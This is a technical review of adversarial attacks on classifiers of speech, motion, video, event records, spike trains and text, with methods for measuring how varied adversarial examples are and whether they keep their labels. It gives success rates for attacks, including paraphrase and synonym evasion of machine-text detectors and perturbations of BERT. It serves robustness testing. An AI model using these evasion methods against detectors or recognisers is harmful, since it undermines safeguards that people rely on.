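### Speech: changing how a sentence sounds

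People can say the same sentence at different speeds and pitches and with different stress, and listeners still hear the same words. Linguists call these features of speech prosody. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) altered prosody instead of adding noise. They illustrate its natural variation with three readings of one sentence, in which the word "tell" lasts 167 milliseconds in an angry voice, 186 in a happy one and 225 in a sad one.

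The attacks targeted speech recognisers and speaker recognisers. A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, so the correct label is whatever words a person hears, and the attack must preserve those words. A speaker recogniser identifies the person talking, so the correct label is the speaker, and the attack must preserve the voice.

SMACK doesn't stretch the original recording. A generative network $G$ produces a new one,

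$$x' = G(t_0, x_0, p),$$

from the sentence's text $t_0$, the original recording $x_0$ and a list of numbers $p$ that controls the prosody from moment to moment. The text keeps the words the same, and the network extracts a summary of the speaker's voice from $x_0$, which the attack leaves alone. The attacker searches only over $p$. This restriction is only as good as the generator, which might slur a word or drift away from the voice. The attack's loss therefore includes a rating from another network that predicts how natural the speech sounds.

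The attacker sees only the speech recogniser's transcripts, which provide no gradient, so the search starts with a genetic algorithm. It scores many candidate lists by the transcripts they produce, then combines and varies the best ones. It can lengthen or shorten a list because some sentences need more control than others. Once a candidate's transcript is close to the target, the attack tries small random changes to $p$, estimates a gradient from the results and refines the values.

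SMACK's score compares the sounds of the words in a transcript as well as their spelling, because comparing letters alone would mislead the search. For example, "back" and "ok" are both two letter edits away from "book", but "back" sounds more like "book".

The researchers used 500 recordings with five target phrases each. Across five speech recognisers, the transcript matched the target phrase exactly in 84.9% of cases on average, ranging from 79.7% to 90.6%. SMACK needed 1,157 queries on average, while an additive attack run on 100 of the same cases needed 9,620. SMACK succeeded less often when the target phrase sounded unlike the original. Against two speaker recognisers, it succeeded in 99.2% of cases. When the researchers played the altered speech through a loudspeaker, the success rate fell to 56.8% at half a metre and 30.4% at two metres, though two additive attacks did worse at both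 distances.

In the listening test, 168 people transcribed short clips and rated their quality from 1 to 5.

| Clip | Words transcribed wrongly | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 2.15% | 3.77 |
| SMACK | 4.68% | 3.58 |
| Additive attack | 18.8% | 1.89 |

The difference from additive noise is large, but each row is based on only four clips. Because so many people heard them, the test measures reactions to those clips well, but it gives little evidence about how SMACK's other clips would sound. It also left out an existing additive attack that uses a model of human hearing to hide its noise.

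For speaker recognition, the listeners compared each altered clip with a real recording of the person the system had mistaken it for. They answered wrongly or were unsure for 7.82% of these pairs, compared with 4.6% for unaltered recordings of two different people. They could usually hear that the altered voice wasn't the target's. But label preservation requires the clip to still sound like the original speaker, and nobody asked the listeners about that, so a clip that sounded like a third person would have passed the test.

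*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that SMACK clips made for one commercial recogniser also worked on others. It notes that people nearby can hear the clips, since they closely resemble ordinary speech. The attack therefore depends on listeners noticing nothing odd.

Speech altered by SMACK can sound natural and still be detected. In the original tests, a detector designed for additive attacks separated altered from ordinary speech with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for additive examples but only 0.534 for SMACK examples, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) repeated the attack on one of the same recognisers and got a similar success rate of 87.6%. Its detector, which uses 70 versions of the recogniser saved during training, caught 95.74% of the successful examples when set to reject 1% of genuine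 recordings.

### Movement: keeping the body intact

Motion-capture systems and depth cameras record a person's movement as a skeleton, with three coordinates per joint in every frame. A classifier then labels the action, such as jumping or putting on a shoe. A skeleton of 25 joints has only 75 numbers per frame, so changes are hard to hide, and viewers quickly notice a single joint out of place.

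*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) presents its method, CIASA, as the first attack on deep networks for this task. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) expressed the body's constraints as equations and searched for attacks that satisfied them. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, paid more attention to what viewers notice. Their attack, SMART, changes the joint positions $q$ directly, but its loss includes a penalty on visible damage to the movement:

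$$L_p = 0.7\,\ell_{bone} + 0.3\,\ell_{dyn}, \qquad \ell_{dyn} = 0.6\,\|q - \hat q\|^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot q - \ddot{\hat q}\|^2.$$

Here $\hat q$ is the altered motion, and the two dots denote acceleration. The first term, $\ell_{bone}$, measures the squared change in bone lengths in each frame.

The bone term penalizes moving one end of a bone along its length far more than moving it sideways. If a bone is 30 cm long, moving one end 1 cm along the bone changes its length by 1 cm, while moving it 1 cm sideways changes the length by less than 0.02 cm. The attack can therefore swing a limb slightly with little penalty but can't easily stretch it.

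The acceleration term penalizes jitter. If one coordinate is off by $h$ in every frame, its acceleration doesn't change, and the dynamics loss is $0.6h^2$ per frame. If the error alternates between $+h$ and $-h$, the acceleration changes by $4h$, and the loss rises to $0.6h^2 + 0.4 \times 16h^2 = 7h^2$, almost twelve times as much. SMART compares the altered motion's acceleration with the original's, so it avoids flattening jumps and kicks, which smoothing the motion outright would do.

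The attacker needs the classifier's gradients and takes at most 300 steps of gradient descent from the original motion. Across three datasets and five classifiers, SMART made the classifiers mislabel 92.5% to 100% of motions. With a randomly chosen target label, success ranged from 40.2% to 100%. Such variation is to be expected, because turning running into a squat takes a much larger change than turning "clapping over the head" into "raising two hands".

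Transfer was even less predictable. Examples built on the network 2s-AGCN fooled three unseen networks at least 97.7% of the time but fooled a fourth, MSG3D, only 3.08% of the time. Examples built on either DGNN or AS-GCN, two of those three networks, rarely fooled the other, with success rates of 7.24% and 10.90%. A tester who tried only one surrogate could therefore have judged a model safe or defenceless depending on which surrogate they chose.

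SMART moved joints most where they were already moving or accelerating fast. A small time warp would do the same, since it changes each value by the offset times the slope. Some of SMART's changes may therefore be re-timing, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this and instead conclude that the classifiers are too sensitive to fast-moving joints.

In the first of three studies, which had 41 viewers in total, viewers watched an altered motion and chose between its original label and the classifier's wrong one. They chose the original label 93.32% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This study directly tests whether the altered motion keeps its original label, a test that most attacks on time series lack.

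In the second study, viewers compared versions of the attack with different penalties and found SMART's motions the most natural. The version that penalised only displacement and bone length was rated the least natural, below even the version that penalised displacement alone. SMART's changes were generally larger than those of the displacement-only version, so the size of a change did not reliably predict how natural it looked.

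The third study placed the original and altered motions side by side. Viewers saw no difference in 81.9% of cases, even though the researchers also showed the clips at reduced speed. But the result depended on the classifier under attack. In a further comparison, SMART's motions passed as unchanged 90% of the time when the target was the ST-GCN network, 80.83% for 2s-AGCN and only 42.22% for an older recurrent network. 2s-AGCN was the only target on which SMART had a large lead over the other attacks. CIASA scored 49.33% there, and the additive attack used by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues scored 35.33%.

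The viewer studies left out the largest dataset, NTU60, because its original recordings already jitter. Viewers can't detect added jitter in such data, so an attack on it would be easier to hide.

### Video: warping the noise rather than the picture

A video has far more values than a skeleton recording, which makes it hard to attack a video classifier through queries alone. The attacker has to estimate a gradient by changing the video slightly in some direction and observing the effect, but most random directions give almost no information about the gradient. *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) presents GEO-TRAP, an attack that uses geometric transformations to choose better directions.

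Each trial begins with one frame of random noise. The attack copies this frame once for each frame of the video, then shifts and rescales each copy by random amounts. A clip of 16 colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels has 602,112 values, but a trial direction for it depends on only 37,680 numbers. The noise frame accounts for 37,632 of these, and each of the 16 copies adds three.

Let $\pi$ be this direction and $g$ the current estimate of the gradient. The attack queries the classifier with the video moved slightly along $g + \delta\pi$, then along $g - \delta\pi$, where $\delta$ is a small number. The difference between the two losses shows whether $\pi$ points with or against the true gradient, and the attack corrects $g$ accordingly. It then applies a BIM step to the video and clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than 10 out of 255.

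GEO-TRAP is an additive attack that uses a structured transformation in its search but never moves the content of the video. The resulting perturbation need not have the same structure as the trial directions, because the estimate combines many directions, each with new noise and new movements.

The experiments used Jester, a set of hand-gesture videos, and UCF-101, a set of human-action videos. When any wrong label counted as success, GEO-TRAP succeeded on 92.4% to 100% of the Jester videos. It needed an average of 521 to 3,315 queries, depending on the classifier, while the strongest earlier attack, which moved its noise along with the motion in the video, needed 1,906 to 6,269. Targeted attacks on UCF-101 were much harder. Against the TPN classifier, GEO-TRAP succeeded only 40% of the time and needed an average of 141,629 queries.

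The smaller search space doesn't fully explain the reduction in queries. Using the same noise in every frame leaves even fewer numbers to choose, but it gave worse gradient estimates than GEO-TRAP. Li and colleagues suggest that noise that moves coherently disrupts how the classifier processes motion. But allowing more kinds of movement, by adding rotation or both rotation and skew, tended to increase the number of queries.

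A tester could also apply a true time warp to a video, treating each frame as one time step with many channels. But interpolation would blend neighbouring frames, so a fast-moving hand would appear twice. Repeating and dropping whole frames avoids the double image but makes the motion uneven.

### Event records: choosing an order, then the times

A record of purchases or social-media posts is a list of events, each with a time and a type, called a mark. It has no values between events. *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* targets models that read the events so far and predict the time and type of the next one, rather than a label for the whole sequence.

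Adding noise to the times has uneven effects. Suppose a customer buys a phone at hour 1, a case at hour 4 and a charger at hour 5. Delaying everything by ten hours changes nothing that matters. Delaying only the case by an hour and a half places it after the charger, so the model receives a different sequence of types. *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* measures the change as

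$$Dist = \sum_i \Big( \big|(t'_i - t'_1) - (t_i - t_1)\big| + \rho\,\mathbb{1}[c'_i \ne c_i] \Big),$$

where $t_i$ and $c_i$ are the time and mark of the $i$-th event, primes denote the altered record, and $\rho$ is the cost of a mismatched mark. The ten-hour delay has a distance of 0. The delayed case has a distance of $1 + 0.5 + 2\rho$, because the second and third events now have different times and different marks.

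The swap also makes the problem hard for gradient methods. The model's output changes smoothly until two events trade places, then jumps. The attack, PERMTPP, therefore chooses the order first. It picks a permutation $\pi$ of the events, then adds time changes $\epsilon_i$ that make the clock agree with it:

$$t_{\pi_i} + \epsilon_i < t_{\pi_{i+1}} + \epsilon_{i+1}.$$

A record of 50 events has more than $10^{64}$ possible orders, so PERMTPP trains a network to generate one. The network gives a positive score to every pairing of an event with a position. PERMTPP rescales the rows and columns of this score table in turn so that each sums to one. This produces a soft permutation, which gradient methods can handle. A second network then generates the time changes. Penalties discourage large distances and times that break the chosen order. Once trained, both networks can process new records without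 a new search.

A soft permutation may assign 70% of one event and 30% of another to the same position, a mixture that no real record could contain. The penalty on out-of-order times doesn't rule out such mixtures. A tester should round the result to a true permutation and check the order of the times before counting the model's errors.

The table shows how often a Transformer-based model predicted the next event's type correctly. In the transfer test, the surrogate had the same training data as the target model and usually differed from it only in its random seed.

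| Dataset | No attack | PGD, white-box | PERMTPP, white-box | PERMTPP, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao (shopping) | 43.70% | 18.43% | 9.21% | 15.97% |
| Twitter | 60.45% | 59.86% | 55.84% | 56.56% |
| Electricity | 92.95% | 92.90% | 87.96% | 91.87% |
| Health | 63.68% | 63.63% | 42.64% | 61.67% |

The distances differed by no more than 10% between attacks, so the comparison with PGD is fairer than many in this field. Reordering clearly matters on the Health data, where PGD had almost no effect. But nearly all of the effect of reordering there disappeared in the transfer test, even though the surrogate was nearly identical to the target.

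It is less certain that the original answers are still correct for the altered records. The experiment counts a prediction as correct if it matches the event that followed in the real record. But if the attack changes the order of a customer's purchases, a different next purchase may really have become more likely. Some orders are also impossible, such as a refund before the purchase, and the distance is calculated the same way for these swaps as for any others, so a tester needs a list of impossible orders for each type of record.

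### Spike timing: moving events without adding any

Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal, or spike, when its brightness rises or falls, rather than contributing to full frames. Spiking neural networks suit these cameras because they compute with such signals. Earlier attacks on these networks mostly added and removed spikes or changed their values. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, changed only the spikes' timing.

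The attack can move a spike to another time but must keep its pixel and direction of brightness change. It can't create or delete spikes or place two in the same slot. It can move spikes at different pixels independently, whereas a time warp shifts all channels together. The tester limits the largest shift, the sum of all shifts or the number of spikes moved.

The search assigns a probability to each possible new time for every spike. Averaging over these probabilities produces a blurred recording from which the attack can compute gradients. The classifier always receives a valid recording, which the attack makes by placing spikes in order of probability until it reaches the limit. When Yu and colleagues ran the search on the blurred version alone, the attack's success rate on one gesture classifier fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

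The tests used white-box attacks meant to cause any wrong label. The table gives success rates on a gesture dataset whose grid records only whether a spike occurred in each slot.

| Network | Every spike may move one slot | 2,000 spikes moved (1.2%) | 4,000 spikes moved (2.45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking ResNet18 | 98.9% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| VGGSNN | 96.4% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
| SpikingResformer | 92.1% | 90.9% | 99.2% |

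According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeds over 90% of the time while changing fewer than 2% of the spikes. At the limits listed in the table, this holds only for SpikingResformer.

The paper also describes the shifts as within the timing uncertainty of real sensors, which is hard to accept for the test in the first column. That test divides each recording into only ten time slots, so the smallest possible shift is a tenth of the recording. Real timing errors could push a spike into the next slot if it happened just before the boundary, but they wouldn't do this to spikes throughout the recording. The test would be more realistic with a finer grid, or with a rule that only spikes near a boundary may move.

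Contrary to the paper's claim, the attack changes some simple statistics. It preserves the total number of spikes at each pixel, but moving a spike from the third time slot to the fourth lowers the third slot's total and raises the fourth's. The researchers found that the attack tended to move spikes for rising brightness later and spikes for falling brightness earlier. A defender could look for that pattern by counting the two kinds separately in each slot.

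One-slot shifts fooled VGGSNN on gestures 96.4% of the time when the grid stored only the presence of spikes in each slot, but 65.9% of the time when it stored their number. Moving one spike can switch a presence value on or off, but changes a count only slightly. Storing counts left accuracy on unaltered recordings about the same, so it is a useful improvement, though far from a complete defence.

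### Text: no halfway point between words

Attacks on text make discrete changes because a time warp relies on values between recorded steps, and there is no word halfway between "bank" and "loan". Repeating a word also doesn't slow a sentence down the way repeating a sample slows a movement.

Most attacks on text replace individual words. *SEP-Attack* (2026) treats the attack as a search over synonyms for the text's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with a limit on the distance from the original. The number of possible versions grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. Ten words with four synonyms each give $5^{10}$ versions, or almost ten million, since each word can also be left unchanged.

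*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) searches such options with an evolutionary method. It reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, in classifying news by topic from 95.14% to 73.17%. Two earlier attacks left accuracy above 81%, but they changed 7% to 8% of the words, while the new method changed about 12%. The attacks often replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, which is risky in news because the name of a company or team may determine the topic.

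Rewriting a whole sentence is closer to a structured transformation than replacing words with synonyms. *destroR* (2025) attacks Bangla text classifiers using paraphrase and back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. Both methods can change the wording, length and word order together. The attacker has less control over the result than with synonyms, because the rewriting system may drop a detail or a negation.

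Paraphrase is especially useful for testing detectors of machine-written text. The correct label depends on who wrote the text, so a machine's paraphrase of a machine's text keeps its label even if the meaning shifts. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition in which the two winning teams detected 97.7% of machine-written texts across all the attacks. Paraphrase was still one of the hardest attacks to defend against, with a score of 60.6%, close to the 61.3% for synonyms. Only replacing letters with lookalike characters scored lower, at 49.2%, and the organisers note that preprocessing can undo that. They say paraphrase and synonym attacks are difficult because simple cleaning can't restore the original wording.

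Reordering the words of a sentence preserves its meaning only in some cases. In English, "yesterday" can move from the start of a sentence to its end, but swapping the nouns in "the dog bit the man" changes who was hurt. A topic classifier should still give both versions the same label, while a system that extracts facts should give different outputs. Before running the attack, a tester has to decide which reorderings should not change the correct output for the task.

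## Obtaining many different adversarial examples from one input

A single adversarial example shows one way in which a model fails. Repeated attacks on the same recording may reveal different weaknesses, or the same weakness with slightly different noise each time. Training on near-copies makes a model little more robust, because it can learn to resist that one change and remain vulnerable to others. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training on more varied examples helped detectors resist attacks they had not seen, though some of the gains were modest.

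### Measuring how much the examples differ

Each example is the original plus a displacement $\delta$, so the Euclidean distance between two examples made from one input equals the distance between their displacements, $\|\delta_a - \delta_b\|_2$. This distance is good for finding near-copies, but it can be large when one displacement is twice the other, even though both examples make the same change at different strengths.

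The cosine of the angle between two displacements does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The effective rank summarises a whole set. To calculate it, a tester makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of displacements, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

$$r = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

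The effective rank $r$ is 1 if all the displacements are parallel, and $m$ if there are $m$ displacements of equal length, all at right angles to each other. Three displacements at right angles with lengths 2, 1 and 1 have eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, which give $r = 6^2/18 = 2$. This is below 3 only because one displacement is longer than the others. A tester who cares about direction should first scale every displacement to length 1, which gives $r = 3$ here.

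After scaling, the effective rank depends only on the number of examples and the average squared cosine between different examples:

$$r = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,\overline{\cos^2}}.$$

Twenty examples with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair have an effective rank of about 3.5. Adding more examples with the same cosine cannot raise it above 4.

Shifted spikes behave this way. If $X = (0,0,1,0,0,0)$, moving the spike one step later gives the displacement $(0,0,-1,1,0,0)$, and moving it two steps later gives $(0,0,-1,0,1,0)$. The cosine between these displacements is 0.5 because both remove the original peak. In a longer recording, a hundred different delays of one spike would have an effective rank of only 3.9. DTW without a window would count them all as one example, because the distance between any two shifted versions is zero as long as the spike stays away from the ends. DTW is therefore unsuitable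 for removing duplicates when testing which delays a model tolerates.

Squaring the cosine also makes opposite displacements count as the same direction. Delaying a smooth signal slightly and advancing it slightly produce nearly opposite displacements, but a model may withstand one and fail on the other, so the signs of the cosines are worth checking as well as the effective rank.

### How many directions a warp can reach

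To first order, a small time warp changes each value by the time offset times the signal's slope. All channels share one offset per time step, so small warps can change the input in at most one independent direction per step. RacketSports recordings have 6 channels of 30 steps, which limits small warps to 30 of 180 directions. Fixing the two ends removes two of these, and each step where all channels are flat removes another. Heartbeat has 61 channels and 405 steps, so the limit is 405 of 24,705 directions, or 1.6%.

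Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much such a restriction hinders an attack. They ran PGD on image classifiers but confined the noise to a randomly chosen subspace $V$ of the input space $\mathcal{X}$. For a budget $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm with $p > 1$, the success rate depended on

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim \mathcal{X}}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

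A linear model suggests the reason. With an $L_\infty$ budget, each value contributes separately to the loss, so attacking a tenth of the values raises the loss about a tenth as much as attacking all of them. With an $L_2$ budget, the increase depends on the length of the gradient's projection onto the attacked subspace, which shrinks only with the square root of the fraction of values attacked.

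By this rule, an attack on RacketSports limited to 30 of the 180 directions needs about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times the $L_2$ budget to succeed as often as an unrestricted one. On Heartbeat the factor is $\sqrt{61} \approx 7.8$. Godfrey and colleagues found that success dropped significantly only when the subspace contained less than about 10% of the dimensions. A warp on RacketSports therefore has enough directions, but a small warp on Heartbeat may not.

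These figures are only a rough guide, because the directions of a warp depend on the signal and are not random. A model could be unusually sensitive to these directions if the people in its training data all moved at the same speed, while one trained on varied speeds has probably learned to ignore some of them.

Larger warps can move the input outside the first-order directions. Suppose a pen moves through $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Reading one step ahead at the second point displaces it by $(1,0)$, while reading two steps ahead, after the pen has turned, displaces it by $(1,1)$. Small offsets can only move that point horizontally, so the two-step offset adds a direction. The limit of 30 therefore applies only to small warps.

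Other families of transformation add directions that warps lack. For a single channel $x$, a small uniform delay has a displacement proportional to the slope $\dot{x}$, a small change of gain has one proportional to $x$ itself, and a change of offset adds the same number everywhere. The dot product of the first two is

$$\sum_t x_t\,\dot{x}_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_T^2 - x_1^2\big),$$

which is close to zero if the recording starts and ends at the same level. Under the same condition, the delay is also at right angles to the offset. If the mean of the signal is zero, as it is in many UCR series, so are the gain and the offset. Three simple changes from different families can therefore contribute three separate directions, while a hundred delays of one spike contribute fewer than four.

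### Many alignment paths, fewer examples

DTW-AR chooses a random alignment path before it optimises, so each new path is a chance to find a new example. The supply of paths is practically unlimited. A path reaches cell $(i,j)$ from one of three neighbours, so the number of routes to it is

$$N_{i,j} = N_{i-1,j} + N_{i,j-1} + N_{i-1,j-1},$$

with a single route to each cell in the first row and column. This gives 3 paths for sequences of length 2, 13 for length 3, 63 for length 4 and 1,462,563 for length 10.

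However, different paths often lead to the same example. For instance, five different paths perfectly match $X = (0,0,1,0,0)$ with the altered sequence $Z = (0,1,0,0,0)$, in which the spike occurs one step earlier. All five begin with $(1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3)$ and differ only in how they match the zeros that follow. An attack that minimised only the distance along the path would produce the same $Z$ from each.

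Choosing moves at random can also reduce the variety of paths. If the three moves are equally likely and the path must end in the last corner, it tends to stay near the diagonal, typically only about ten steps away halfway through a 405-step recording. Such paths contain many small delays in both directions but rarely a long, sustained one. A tester can get more variety by designing some of the paths, for example one that delays the first third of the recording and another that stretches the middle.

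### DTW-AR's diversity test

Belkhouja and colleagues define PathSim, their score for the gap between two paths $P$ and $Q$, as follows:

$$PathSim(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2T}\Big(\sum_{a \in P}\min_{b \in Q}\|a-b\|_1 + \sum_{b \in Q}\min_{a \in P}\|a-b\|_1\Big).$$

For each cell of either path, PathSim finds the nearest cell of the other path and counts the steps between them. Despite its name, it measures difference, so identical paths score 0. The path $(1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (4,4)$ has three cells one step from the diagonal, and the diagonal has two cells one step from the path. With $T = 4$, PathSim is $(3 + 2)/(2T) = 0.625$.

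Belkhouja and colleagues sampled several paths that differed by this measure and ran DTW-AR on the same series with each path. They counted two of the resulting examples as the same if the distance between them was below a threshold. The table shows the percentage of examples that were unique by Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 98% | 90% | 87% |
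| Epilepsy | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| ERing | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| Heartbeat | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| RacketSports | 99% | 94% | 92% |

By DTW distance, the figures were between 96% and 100%. The version of DTW in the paper's appendix sums unsquared differences over all time steps, so its values can be much larger than the Euclidean distance and exceed the same threshold more easily. These figures therefore don't show that the examples differ more under DTW.

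The thresholds are too small to show useful variety. If a tester made two copies of one adversarial example for RacketSports and added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each copy's 180 values, the copies would typically be $0.01 \times \sqrt{360} \approx 0.19$ apart. That is almost twice the largest threshold, so they would count as different examples. On Heartbeat, the same noise would put them about 2.2 apart. It is more surprising that up to 13% of the examples were within such a small distance of another, even though they came from different paths.

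The percentages also depend on how many paths the researchers used for each series, which the paper doesn't give. An example is more likely to have a near-copy among a hundred others than among four. Because DTW-AR doesn't enforce a distance limit, some examples may also apply the same change at different strengths. Cosines between the changes would reveal this, but the test measures only distances.

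Most importantly, neither the paper nor its appendix compares DTW-AR with random restarts of an additive attack. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points around an image, the angles between the resulting perturbations were close to 90°. If $m$ such perturbations are scaled to the same length, their effective rank is close to the maximum, $m$, so by this measure plain PGD already produces about as much variety as possible.

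Some of that variety is probably left over from the random starting points. Two random noise vectors with 784 values, the size of a small digit image, typically have a cosine between about -0.04 and 0.04, so they are almost at right angles before the attack begins. Parts of the starting noise that don't affect the model may remain in the finished example. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) reports that PGD-type methods tend to move towards the same local optimum, and proposes an attack whose search directions vary more. However, the paper measures the diversity of the points an attack visits during the search, not how much the finished examples differ.

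### Different directions can exploit the same weakness

Early work on image classifiers tried to count the independent directions in which an attack can succeed. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for as many perturbations as possible that were all at right angles to one another and all caused an error. They started from a linear approximation of the loss. Suppose an attack along the gradient needs a length $L$ to change the label, and the budget allows a length $\epsilon$. A perturbation that uses the whole budget then works if its cosine with the gradient is at least $L/\epsilon$. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of directions $k$ satisfies

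$$k \le \left(\frac{\epsilon}{L}\right)^2.$$

A budget of five times the minimum therefore allows up to 25 perpendicular directions, provided the input has at least that many dimensions. The paper's explanation wrongly describes the number as falling when the budget grows.

On images of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions for a fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second network. For a pair of CNNs, they found an average of 15.18 directions, of which only 2.24 transferred. The count depended strongly on the search method. A method that found one perturbation and then searched for another at right angles to it averaged only 2.58 on the fully connected network.

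The derivation also shows why perpendicular perturbations can exploit the same weakness. A linear classifier with two labels has a gradient that points in the same direction everywhere, so the classifier's only weakness is that it responds to movement in that direction. With a large enough budget, an attack can still find 25 perpendicular perturbations that each move the input slightly along the gradient, and their effective rank would be 25.

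Two papers suggest that neural networks behave partly like this. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations have a low-rank structure, and that black-box attacks become more efficient when they search only the corresponding subspace. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a subspace from the network's structure at a given input. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace reduced attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it only to 25.42%. Most of the damage therefore came from directions in the subspace derived from the network's structure.

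This is consistent with the wide angles that Mądry and colleagues measured, because two perturbations can be almost perpendicular overall and still share the small component that fools the model. However, Mądry and colleagues argued that a subspace does not capture all attacks, since some of their perturbations pointed against the gradient.

A tester can apply the same idea to a set of examples by finding one successful displacement, removing its direction from each of the others, and running the classifier again. If an example still fools the model, it probably relies on something else. If it no longer does, it may have depended on the shared direction, or it may have been barely strong enough and stopped working because the removal made it smaller. Removing a random direction of the same size for comparison, as the Householder experiment did with subspaces, helps to distinguish these two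 explanations. The altered sequence may no longer be a valid warp, but this doesn't matter because the tester uses it only for diagnosis.

### Edits and noise lead to different mistakes

The labels a model gives to altered sequences are another sign of variety. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura and colleagues) compares confusion matrices, which count how often the model mistook each digit for each other digit, for AITE's insert-and-delete edits and the additive attacks PGD and CW.

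| Original digit | Frequent wrong label under AITE | Frequent wrong label under PGD and CW |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |

Under AITE, the digit "9" also tended to become "1" or "7". Tamura and colleagues conclude that a "2" is closer to a "4" in timing but closer to a "7" in space. The matrices support the more modest conclusion that re-timing and noise move some digits across different decision boundaries of the same classifier. A tester who used only PGD and CW would have missed the frequent confusion of "2" with "4".

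The size of the changes probably doesn't explain the difference, because CW made smaller changes than PGD, yet both made the classifier read "2" as "7". But the attacks didn't fool the classifier on the same digits. It still recognised 25.5% of the digits after AITE, 12.4% after PGD and 0.69% after CW. It may still have recognised some of the "2"s after AITE that it read as "7" after CW, so a comparison limited to digits on which all three attacks succeeded would be stronger evidence.

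AITE produces only one example for each input and surrogate, because the salience scores fully determine which points it inserts and deletes. A tester could get more by choosing at random among the few best positions in each round or by using several surrogates. Both changes would weaken the attack if the second-best positions matter much less to the classifier.

### Collecting a varied set

Varying the input during an attack's search is different from producing varied examples. Many transfer attacks on images randomly resize and pad the image at each step to try to find an example that works on other models. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that this helps when the surrogate model was trained normally but often makes transfer worse when it was adversarially trained. A tester who tries random re-timing for the same purpose should therefore also run the attack without it, especially if the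 surrogate was adversarially trained.

The following procedure aims for variety in the finished set.

1. Choose several families of transformation that make sense for the signal, such as a time warp, insert-and-delete edits and a change of gain.
2. Vary the starting point within each family. For DTW-AR, this means choosing paths that delay different parts of the recording, not just drawing more random ones.
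3. Vary the target label. A classifier with six labels has five possible wrong targets for each input, so four paths per target give twenty runs. Examples with different wrong labels must have ended up in different regions of the classifier's input space, even if their displacements are similar.
4. Apply one distance limit to all the results, and keep only those that the model misclassifies.
5. Remove near-copies. Sort the examples by the size of the change, keep the smallest, and then keep each further example only if its cosine with every one already kept is below a limit such as 0.9. Compare only examples with the same wrong label, so that similar changes with different effects survive.
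6. Scale the remaining displacements to length 1 and compute the effective rank. Report it with the number of examples and a count of the wrong labels.
7. Do the same for an equal number of PGD examples from random restarts.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters. Suppose twenty runs produce seventeen copies of one example and one copy each of three others, all with the same wrong label, and the four distinct displacements are at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues are 17, 1, 1 and 1, so the effective rank is only 1.4. Removing the duplicates raises it to 4. Reporting both values shows how many distinct examples the attack found and how often it returned to the same one.

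## Checking that an altered sequence is plausible and keeps its label

A varied set of examples can still include sequences that no sensor could have recorded and sequences whose correct label has changed. A model's errors on either kind are little evidence of how robust it is. The tester therefore has to check that each altered sequence is close to the original, that it could be a real recording, and that the original label is still correct.

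Whether an altered sequence is close to its original, whether it is plausible and whether it keeps its label are separate questions. A heart trace with a faint sawtooth added is close to its original and supports the same diagnosis, but no heart produces such a trace. A second recording of the same patient an hour later is real and supports the same diagnosis, but it may be far from the first by every distance measure. Traces from a healthy and a diseased heart can also be close together. Distances are quick to compute, so a tester can start with them, but they measure only closeness.

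### Do the classes overlap within the distance limit?

A distance limit protects the label only if sequences from other classes lie outside it. To test this, the tester finds the distance from each original $X$, with label $y$, to the nearest real sequence with a different label:

$$d_{other}(X) = \min_{Y:\, label(Y) \ne y} DIST(X, Y).$$

If the altered sequence is further from $X$ than $d_{other}(X)$, the limit that admitted it would also admit a real recording from another class.

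Belkhouja and colleagues found this problem on the movement dataset WISDM. Some pairs of series with different labels are within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, while PGD and FGSM need a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. An attack with that budget could in principle turn a series for one activity into a series for another, and the model's correct answer would then count as an error.

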